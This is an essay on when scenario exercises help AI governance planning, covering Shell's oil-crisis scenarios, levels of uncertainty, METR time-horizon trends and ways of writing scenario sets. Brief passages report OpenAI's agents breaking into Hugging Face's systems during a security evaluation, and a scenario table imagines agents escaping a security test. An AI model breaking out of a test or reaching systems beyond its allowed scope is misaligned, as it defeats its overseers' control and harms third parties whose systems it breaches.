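# When scenario exercises help AI governance planning and when they are premature

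## What scenario exercises are and what it means to run one too early

A scenario exercise is any organised use of scenarios by a group to inform its plans. A scenario is a coherent account of how the present could lead to one possible future, offered as plausible rather than as a prediction. Companies and public bodies have run such exercises since the 1950s, on subjects from nuclear war to the price of oil. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now run them on artificial intelligence. The exercises take staff time and senior people's attention, so it matters whether there is anything to decide yet.

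### Three answers to one question

Suppose a government wants to know how to prepare for AI that can do most office work. It could commission a forecast, a scenario set or a tabletop exercise, and it would get something different from each. (The details that follow are invented.)

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen. Here it might be a 40 per cent chance that such AI exists by the end of 2030. The finance ministry can use that figure in a cost estimate, and anyone can check the forecasters' record once enough of their dates have passed. But a minister who accepts the figure still does not know what would happen when the AI arrived, so she cannot tell whether retraining grants would help people or prepare them for jobs that will soon disappear too.

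A scenario set contains several scenarios that differ on what is most uncertain and most important. In one, the software is cheap, and within two years most firms have adopted it and stopped hiring junior staff. In another, it is just as capable, but courts and professional bodies require a named person to sign off each piece of work, so offices change slowly. In a third, a few foreign companies own the systems, and the profits that replace clerks' wages fall outside the country's tax base. Officials then ask how each candidate policy, such as the retraining grant or a shift of taxation from wages to profits, would fare in each future. This lets them compare policies without agreeing on how likely each future is.

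In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or executives and decide how to respond to an imagined crisis. For example, senior civil servants from the labour ministry, the central bank and the benefits agency might meet for an afternoon. A facilitator tells them that four large insurers have dismissed 30,000 claims handlers in a week and, an hour later, that the benefits agency's website has failed. The players must say who acts, under what legal power and with what money. They leave with a list of gaps, such as two agencies that each thought the other was in charge, or job-loss figures that nobody collects.

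*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating the method, collects the usual tests of a scenario. It should be plausible, which here means only that it can happen, however unlikely. It should be internally consistent, so a story in which most clerks lose their jobs while income-tax receipts hold steady needs an explanation. It should also be relevant to the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects. Finally, the scenarios in a set must differ from each other in structure. Three stories in which unemployment reaches 6, 8 and 10 per cent fail this test because only the number changes.

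The best-known case for scenarios over forecasts comes from Pierre Wack, a French economist who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, but thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will resemble today's, so their forecasts do well for years and then fail at turning points, when a whole strategy may depend on them. He noted that in the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982; it shrank by 1.8 per cent. He was equally critical of scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. His argument shows that forecasters miss turning points but leaves open whether scenario writers catch them. The usual evidence that they do is Shell's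 experience in 1973.

### From war planning to the oil price

The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation began using scenario planning in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). RAND is an American research institute with close ties to the military, and today it runs crisis games on AI. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the corporate method back to American projects for thermonuclear defence. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations, with Shell as an early client.

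The Americans tended to assign probabilities to outcomes, while the French, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, were more interested in what ought to happen. In their history *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report that Shell's planners avoided both approaches and sought plausible scenarios first of all. Most later practice descends from Shell's. In the early 2000s, US government analysts estimated that 85 per cent of the scenario studies they surveyed followed Shell's process or derived from it.

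In 1965 Shell installed a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack's team presented a first set of four scenarios in 1971, but top management could not use them. For the next set, the planners compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its capacity to spend the revenue. According to Wack, no country had both ample oil and ample use for the money, so none had a reason to pump enough to meet forecast demand. He came to treat the coming supply squeeze as a predetermined element, his term for something already certain whose consequences have yet to appear.

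In September 1972 Wack showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three began with a disruption of supply around 1975, when a major price agreement came up for renegotiation, and differed over whether private enterprise, governments or nobody would solve the problem. The other three assumed there would be enough oil. Wack used these to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One, which the team called "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to run down their reserves to meet their customers' needs, and no war or accident at a time when the world had no spare capacity. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers imposed an embargo.

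### What Shell claimed and what historians make of it

Shell (2013) made the strongest version of the claim in a book marking forty years of its scenario practice. The company wrote that the oil crisis, in which crude rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks, shocked the global economy but not Shell. It said it responded faster than its competitors and gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them.

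Wack's own account is more modest. He had placed the disruption in 1975. He wrote that in the months after his presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for it, and that only the embargo convinced the doubters. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, points out in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, little more than half the price that followed. He recalls giving Shell's chairman a best guess of $10 to $12 before he joined. A fifty-year-old memory is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, one well-informed forecaster predicted the price better than any of the scenarios did.

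Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario operation and found "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies. They judged that narrower scenarios, such as those on a single project or country, helped Shell make better decisions, while global ones helped only indirectly. Both had worked for Shell and admire the practice, which makes their finding more convincing.

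Historians disagree about how much of the story is true. According to Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations and sees the story mainly as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull disputes this view. From Wack's papers and British government archives, he concludes that the work did influence the company and, less directly, Edward Heath's government. He adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages, so such foresight was not unique to firms that used scenarios. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, also used Wack's archive. She thinks Shell used scenarios mainly to promote pictures of the future in which large oil companies still had a leading and respectable place, rather than to predict events. At the time, oil producers and environmentalists were both describing oil as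 a limited resource.

The clearest link between a scenario and an investment is Shell's costly purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson connects the purchase to work from 1971 in which Shell's planners described a world that turned to coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. So the scenarios did sometimes influence investment, though not always to Shell's benefit. It also seems safe to say that Shell's top managers had thought through a supply disruption before the oil crisis happened. But the evidence that this made Shell richer or quicker than its rivals is thin, and much of it comes from Shell.

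### What an exercise can be for

Some of the dispute over Shell is about what the scenarios were supposed to achieve. An exercise can help an institution choose a policy or, as tabletop exercises usually do, find gaps in how it would respond to a crisis. It can also change how the participants think, which Wack adopted as his real aim after the 1972 presentation interested managers but didn't alter what most of them did. Exercises can build contacts too. One member of Shell's team told Wilkinson and Kupers that a year spent writing scenarios with the Chinese government had given insights into its thinking that no businessperson would get across a negotiating table. Andersson's account suggests that exercises can also serve to persuade outsiders, a purpose sponsors are less likely to state in the invitation.

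An exercise can fail at one of these and succeed at another. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, the home of American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios for the centre's future. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the old assumptions. The exercise had failed as a way of choosing a strategy, but the integrator idea continued to circulate, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. One of the two researchers behind the case had worked inside NASA for more than three decades, which gives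 the study its detail but also makes it hard to say how much of the change would have happened anyway as private spaceflight grew.

### Premature, redundant and late

In a video Shell published, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenario planning is about how people make decisions now, and that the worst temptation is to think it is about the future. Bad timing is easiest to recognise when we think of scenario planning this way.

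A scenario exercise is premature if people run it before there is a decision it could change, or before they know enough to write scenarios that differ in ways that matter to that decision. A couple would make both mistakes if they planned for rain, heat and snow at their wedding before choosing a month or a town. They would have no venue to book yet, and they wouldn't know which kinds of weather to plan for.

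A scenario exercise is redundant if the matter is already settled, or if the same option is best in every scenario. A household with a hole in its roof gains nothing from comparing mild winters with hard ones, because it should fix the roof in either case.

Whether a scenario exercise is too early depends on when the decision it informs will be made. The distance to the event matters only through its effect on that decision. Shell's managers in 1972 did not know when a disruption would come, but they were ordering tankers and refineries that would take years to build and many more to pay for themselves. In 1973, Wack therefore added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis arrived 5 or 15 years late, roughly the time Shell needed to bring a new facility into service and the time it needed to write off the cost. These let him measure how much the company would regret having prepared too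 soon. A government can also plan around its decisions when it considers AI and office work. If its unemployment insurance law comes up for renewal next spring, an exercise this autumn can inform changes to the law, even if the software is ten years away. If no such choice is open, even a vivid set of futures will probably go unused. And if the only proposal is to collect better figures on which jobs are disappearing, officials can skip the exercise and collect them, because doing so is cheap and useful in all three of the futures sketched above.

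Whether a scenario exercise is premature can also depend on its purpose. Shell's four scenarios of 1971 were premature as a basis for investment because managers could not act on them. Wack still thought them indispensable, because writing them taught his team which questions to study next. An institution that wants only to educate its own analysts can therefore start sooner than one that wants to choose a policy, as long as it does not present the first scenarios to ministers as a guide to action.

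The opposite error is to hold the exercise after the decision. A family that signs the contract for a house and then studies how the neighbourhood might change may learn something about when to sell, but it is too late to use that knowledge to decide whether to buy. Institutions tend to keep holding such exercises as a ritual. Wack borrowed the phrase "corporate rain dance" for a yearly planning round that has no effect on later events but is used to explain them. Reporting rules can encourage the same habit. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of the climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Many of the firms treated the work as a disclosure to complete, and only some could point to a change in investment, business model or risk management. The study relied on public reports, so it may have missed uses that companies did not disclose.

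## Separating what is already settled about AI from what is open

An institution making a decision has to work out which parts of the future could change that decision. Scenarios that vary the parts already settled waste participants' time. Separating what is settled from what is open is difficult with AI because several of its best-known trends have been regular but are not certain to continue.

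### Rain on the upper Ganges

Wack used heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges basin to illustrate a predetermined element, which is certain or nearly certain before its effects appear. Anyone who hears of the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, then three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. People in Benares therefore have about a week to prepare without needing a weather forecast.

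Wack learned to look for such elements after an early trial at Shell's French company. His team combined two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios. The resulting strategies were simplistic and contradicted each other. But when the planners studied the uncertainties more closely, they found that some outcomes that had looked possible were not. In their later work, for example, the number of years Iran's oil would last at the current rate of production fell quickly in all of the 1971 scenarios. They concluded that Iran, like any government in its position, would stop trying to pump more and try to raise the price instead.

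Sorting what is settled from what is open comes before writing scenarios because it removes futures that cannot happen. It also shows decision makers how much is still uncertain, which Wack thought they had a right to know. He thought some elements were always predetermined, but seldom enough for a single forecast. Among the open questions, decision makers most need to find the critical uncertainties, whose answers would change which policy is best.

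A predetermined element can still leave a lot open. By 1973 Wack's team was sure that the oil price would rise rapidly during the decade, but it didn't know when the rise would come, how large it would be, or how governments would respond. Wack said that only two developments could delay it: a discovery as large as the Middle East's reserves in a place that could easily spend the revenue, or the seizure of producing countries by their customers. Anyone who calls a matter settled could usefully say, as Wack did, what would prove them wrong.

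### Four levels of uncertainty

*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) offers a finer scale than settled and open. The three McKinsey consultants had noticed that executives tended to treat the future as either predictable or hopelessly uncertain, and in the second case went with their gut or put off deciding. Their scale measures "residual uncertainty", which is what remains after the best possible analysis. An airline's uncertainty about a new rival's costs may not be residual, because the airline may not have done the research.

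| Level | What analysis can establish | Tools they recommend | Their example | An AI question of this kind (not theirs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear-enough future | One forecast, precise enough to choose a strategy | Market research, analysis of competitors' costs, discounted cash flow | An airline facing a low-cost entrant | When must a seller of hiring software meet the EU's high-risk duties? |
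| 2. Alternate futures | A few distinct outcomes | Decision analysis, option valuation, game theory | US telephone companies waiting for Congress to deregulate in 1995 | Will a legislature pass the AI bill now before it? |
| 3. A range of futures | The ends of a range, with no natural scenarios inside it | Research on latent demand, technology forecasting, scenario planning | A consumer-goods firm that might win 10 or 30 per cent of customers in India | How long a task will AI agents complete in two years? |
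| 4. True ambiguity | Not even the range, and perhaps not all the variables | Analogies, pattern recognition, nonlinear dynamic models | Investing in Russia in 1992 | How would politics work if AI systems did all research? |

Scenario planning appears at level 3, although planners also write out distinct outcomes at level 2. At level 2 the outcomes are already defined, such as a bill passing or failing, while at level 3 planners must choose which points in a range to develop into scenarios. Courtney and colleagues advised writing no more than four or five scenarios, each with its own implications for strategy, that together cover the probable range rather than everything possible.

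At level 4, they suggested asking what one would have to believe about the future to justify an investment, then watching for early signs that the belief is realistic. They considered such situations rare and temporary. For example, by 1997 greater political stability had moved entry into Russia from level 4 to level 3 for most industries. An institution facing level 4 may therefore do better to commission scenarios only once it can identify a range of possible futures.

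The scale comes from consulting experience, and the article contains no test of whether firms that match their tools to the level do better than firms that don't. The scale is useful in practice because it makes people classify one decision at a time. They can assign a level to each question in the last column of the table, but not to "the future of AI" as a whole.

### What is built, what is trending and what is open

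The most certain facts about AI's future are physical. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Fortune reported in August that the chip designer Nvidia had made $89 billion in data-centre revenue in one quarter. Barring a disaster, most of that hardware will still be running next year. A government can plan on the hardware existing, but it can't infer from that alone who will rent the capacity or what they will run on it.

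Laws with fixed start dates look almost as firm. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported both dates when EU negotiators provisionally agreed on them.

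Until this summer, the first of those dates was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. The EU wanted more time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses would need to comply. The same amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

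A firm that treated August 2026 as settled was relying on the law as written, but the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to delay the date was a warning that it could change. Legislatures can move the dates they set, so a legal deadline is less certain than the downstream flow of rain that has already fallen. Wack's habit of naming what could prove him wrong would have helped. The obvious possibility to name was that the standards would not be ready, and a compliance officer could have checked on them each quarter.

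The next category is trends, which have a clear direction and a fairly steady rate, though either could change. Spending is one example. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Another is general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167.

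A third trend, and the one planners quote most, is growth in the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

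Other questions are still open, and people can describe the possible answers but can't say which is more likely. Most of these questions depend on whether AI will automate AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster results.

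*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sets out three views of what would follow from automating AI research. In the first, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders have years to watch it happen. In the second, the feedback compresses years of progress into months or weeks inside a company before the wider economy changes much. In the third, bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas persist, so a decade or more might separate fully automated research from AI far beyond human ability. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* supports part of the third view, suggesting that even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on how far they can work in parallel could hold progress back.

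How states will react is open too. The EU postponed some duties and added bans in a single regulation. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI while leading executives were urging caution. It is also unclear who will control the most capable systems. A company can have such a system for some time before it sells access, and law or strategy may keep it from selling access at all. Sarma and colleagues point out that if abilities improved quickly inside companies while the economy adopted them slowly, outsiders would see little of the change until the companies decided what to release.

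### One trend, three answers

The time horizon can show how much room a well-established trend leaves. If a quantity doubles at a constant rate, its value after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the value now and d is the doubling time, in the same units as t. Suppose that the best model today has a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours and that a ministry wants to plan for two years from now. It then needs a doubling time, and it can find at least three respectable ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days (88.6 before rounding) for models released since 2024. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put it at roughly four months.

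| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 4,800 hours | about 120 |
| 4 months | 6 | about 1,000 hours | about 26 |
| 196 days | 3.7 | about 210 hours | about 5 |

At the slowest of the three growth rates, an AI agent could complete half of the software projects that take a skilled person five weeks. At the fastest, it could complete half of those that take more than two years, which is 23 times as long. All three estimates assume steady exponential growth, so the range is this wide even for someone who fully accepts that assumption.

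These numbers are an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the calculation starts at that limit. Even below it, there is little evidence for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in METR's set that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

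An error in the starting value matters far less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon today were 30 per cent lower, every answer in the table would also be 30 per cent lower, but with a four-month doubling time the trend would make up the difference in about two months. The doubling time depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. METR also had results for fewer models on the new set, but the two groups of models largely overlapped.

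Past data are a poor guide to when growth might slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. It has seen no sign of levelling off, which supports extrapolating a few months ahead. But a curve that will level off also looks exponential early on, and METR notes that small differences in the data would then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

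The tasks used to measure time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A labour ministry would therefore be badly wrong to read "1,000 hours" as half a year of any office job.

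A ministry might have to decide whether to keep paying for a three-year degree in software testing. Even if the whole profession agreed that time horizons will keep growing exponentially, the ministry would still not know whether graduates will be supervising month-long projects or have no projects to supervise. It would also need to know whether clients will accept software that no person has checked, which can't be determined from any value of d. The trend narrows the scenarios worth writing, since a future in which AI can manage only an afternoon's programming is now hard to defend, but it gives no basis for choosing among the remaining scenarios.

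### Is AI's course predetermined?

Some people go further and conclude from the trends that the course of AI is fixed and governments can only adapt to it. If they are right, most scenario exercises on AI are useful only as preparation for one known future.

The best evidence for the claim is the steady growth of the inputs. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Performance has improved predictably with computing power and data across several orders of magnitude (a "scaling law"). Sarma and colleagues rate six signals for robustness and give the top grade, "High", to computing trends, capital investment and the movement of expert forecasts towards earlier dates. The investment is also far larger than in earlier AI booms. The most ambitious project of the 1980s wave, a database of common-sense knowledge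 called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

Their other grades are lower, with "Medium" for the continuation of scaling laws and "Low" for forecasts of specific dates and of economic effects. The grades measure how consistent and independent each signal is, but they don't measure how accurately it predicts a date. On this reading, the supply of computing power is fairly predictable for the next few years, but how people will use it is not. Computing power is necessary but not sufficient for more capable AI.

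Their review cannot settle how fixed the future is, because it largely assumes that the present trajectory of investment and improvement will continue. Its grades are also the judgement of a small team working from published literature. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review is still useful as evidence of an informed view.

Events since it appeared have tested the assumption. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our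 alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused the training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests.

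If all progress stopped for two weeks and then resumed at a four-month doubling time, the time horizon on any later date would be about 8 per cent lower than otherwise, which is too little to notice on a chart that covers several years. The summer pauses covered only some of the work at two companies, and the Epoch index was still close to its trend in September. The late-September pause could matter more because it has no announced end. Together, the pauses show that the trend depends on decisions that a few executives can reverse within days, but not that it has slowed. Competitors who carry on could also make up for some of the progress that a pausing company loses.

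Supply could limit the trend even if no one chooses to stop. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032, though AI-generated text may partly replace it. They also list shortages of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes of another "AI winter", as past periods when progress and funding dried up are known. Wack, who worked on Shell's scenarios, wrote that oil had enjoyed the steadiest growth of any major industry before 1973, and he identified aAI-independent precedent in the supply limit that was predetermined to end that growth. The most certain fact about AI's next few years might also be a constraint. New computing centres take years to plan and build, so planners could learn more about capacity in 2028 from orders already placed than from a fitted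 curve.

The comparison with the Ganges also fails because forecasts of AI can affect its development, while a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. Optimistic forecasts bring in money and talented people, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may do the reverse. The classic case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry built its shared plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

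Investment in AI may now work in a similar way. As Sarma and colleagues observe, the firms that spend the most often predict the fastest progress, so their spending and their predictions are not independent evidence. A company may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will make that progress first. But expecting an advance can also slow it. Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the coming Astra model would reach a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, and that it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls.

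AI's course is only partly predetermined. More computing power will come into use over the next year or two, and AI models will very probably handle longer tasks than they do now. Whether the pace holds depends on investors, a handful of companies and governments. An official planning for one of those governments should be especially careful not to treat the pace as fixed, because her own ministry may be able to influence it.

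### How far forecasters still disagree

If the course of AI development were settled, people who study it closely should have begun to agree on when the main events will happen. They most often forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

The earliest forecasts come from the heads of AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one or two years. In early 2026 the central estimate for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting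 records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panellist gave that an 80 per cent chance.

These dates differ partly because the definitions differ. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, while Metaculus uses a lower bar. Even questions that sound alike can get very different answers. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because a new technology can take years to affect the economy. Factories, for example, took decades to become more productive after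 they first adopted electricity.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. They trace much of this to disagreements about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough, how fast the economy will adopt them, and what happens once AI can do AI research.

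Opinions have also shifted. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025 about early dates for AGI. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress. *AI 2027*'s lead author, whose widely read scenario depicts rapid progress, had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025.

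Sarma and colleagues say that the range of estimates has narrowed and that nearly every method now gives earlier dates than it did five years ago, so an institution that still plans for AGI in the second half of the century should explain why. But their review also describes the competing positions as implying timelines from months to decades. That range still covers most of the dates that matter when planning a law that takes three years to pass or a power station that takes ten to build.

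Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. Averaging the forecasts would hide this disagreement. The mean of 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which neither camp expects and no one has reason to plan for. Not every disagreement needs a scenario, however. A government that wants to hire people who can test AI models has good reason to do so under all of these dates, so when AGI will arrive is an open question but not a critical uncertainty for that decision. It becomes a critical uncertainty when the government must choose between, say, emergency powers over AI companies now and a slower law with wider support.

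## How scenario sets about AI are written

After planners separate the open questions about AI from the settled ones, they have to choose which futures to write about. Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers, and few officials will read more than five scenarios. Writers narrow the choice by covering every combination of answers to two questions, by sampling combinations of answers to several, or by following one path in detail.

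### Crossing two uncertainties

Abdelwahed and colleagues describe a typical workshop in which experts list the factors that could shape the future of their topic and often build the scenarios around the two they consider most uncertain. The experts define two extremes for each factor and write a story for each of the four combinations.

Suppose a small European government must decide whether to sign a ten-year contract with one American AI company to run its public services. It could write scenarios that combine different rates of AI progress with different numbers of developers controlling the most advanced systems.

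| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid progress** | The contract secures access to the best AI, but the company can raise its prices or withdraw the service. | Rivals overtake the supplier within a year, and the government is stuck with an outdated system. |
| **Gradual progress** | The service works well, but there is nobody else to turn to when the contract ends. | Free models do the same job, so the government overpays for most of the decade. |

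A minister can see from the grid that a right to cancel after two years would be valuable in the right-hand column but of little use in the left-hand one, where she has no alternative supplier.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk from AI, argued for scenario planning in a 2024 essay, saying that forecasts gave AI governance too little guidance. In one tournament, for example, skilled forecasters and AI experts debated for months and still disagreed about the risk of extinction. The essay was part of the group's research programme and was written for other researchers, so it was not tied to a particular decision.

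The essay also explains why planners should consider their questions in combination instead of one at a time. Someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and would certainly prefer that making AI safe turned out to be easy. But if it is easy, AGI in five years might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. Hua and Belfield used five variables, with 486 possible combinations, to study how well EU competition law would work in different AI futures. They examined each variable separately, which kept the work manageable but meant they could not find interactions of this kind.

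The two-axis method fails when one uncertainty drives the other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the first developer to automate AI research might gain decades of progress in months and leave everyone else behind. If so, rapid progress tends to produce a dominant developer, and the situation in the top right-hand box of the grid may not last long. The method also leaves out every uncertainty except the two chosen as axes. The grid above omits the possibility that the AI cannot be reliably controlled, which might matter more to the government than the price. Wack's early trial at Shell's French company had a similar weakness, since it crossed two obvious uncertainties before anyone had studied what drove them.

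### Sampling every combination

Planners who want to include more than two uncertainties can turn each into a yes-or-no question and write a scenario for every combination of answers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to help governments work out what they would need in an AI crisis. It was a pilot by an unfunded team, and no government had asked for it. They chose three questions for each of four kinds of threat, which gives eight combinations per threat. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted alone or waited for human approval. The table gives an example of each of the eight combinations, but the examples are not from the paper.

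| Intended? | Access | Who acts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | AI alone | A state releases AI agents into a rival's power grid. |
| Yes | Few | Person approves | An intelligence agency picks targets from weaknesses its AI has found. |
| Yes | Many | AI alone | Criminals leave agents to extort money from hospitals unsupervised. |
| Yes | Many | Person approves | Thousands of fraudsters send out attacks that a free model wrote. |
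| No | Few | AI alone | A company's agents escape from a security test and break into another firm. |
| No | Few | Person approves | An engineer accepts an AI-written update that halts a payment network. |
| No | Many | AI alone | Millions of office agents overload the same service while doing routine tasks. |
| No | Many | Person approves | Administrators everywhere follow the same bad AI advice and leave the same gap open. |

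Most people imagining an AI cyberattack would probably think of one in the top half. The method requires writers to fill in the bottom half too. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to belong there.

Every extra question doubles the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 factors, some with several possible values, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Four scenarios are few enough to read, but they are only as good as the experts' forecasts, which scenario planners were trying not to rely on. Anyone who starts with more than three or four questions therefore has to discard most of the combinations, and deciding how to do so takes much of the judgement in the exercise.

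### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, based its scenarios on nine questions. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenarios to inform policymakers in general, not to support a particular decision. The centre introduces them with the two axes in the grid above, pace and concentration, but this is a simplification. According to the centre's methodology, the team began with 25 factors that could alter major policy choices and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for instance, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It then turned each remaining factor into a question with a threshold, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

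Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten families, and revised the draft scenarios with a panel of 20 experts. It ended up with five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

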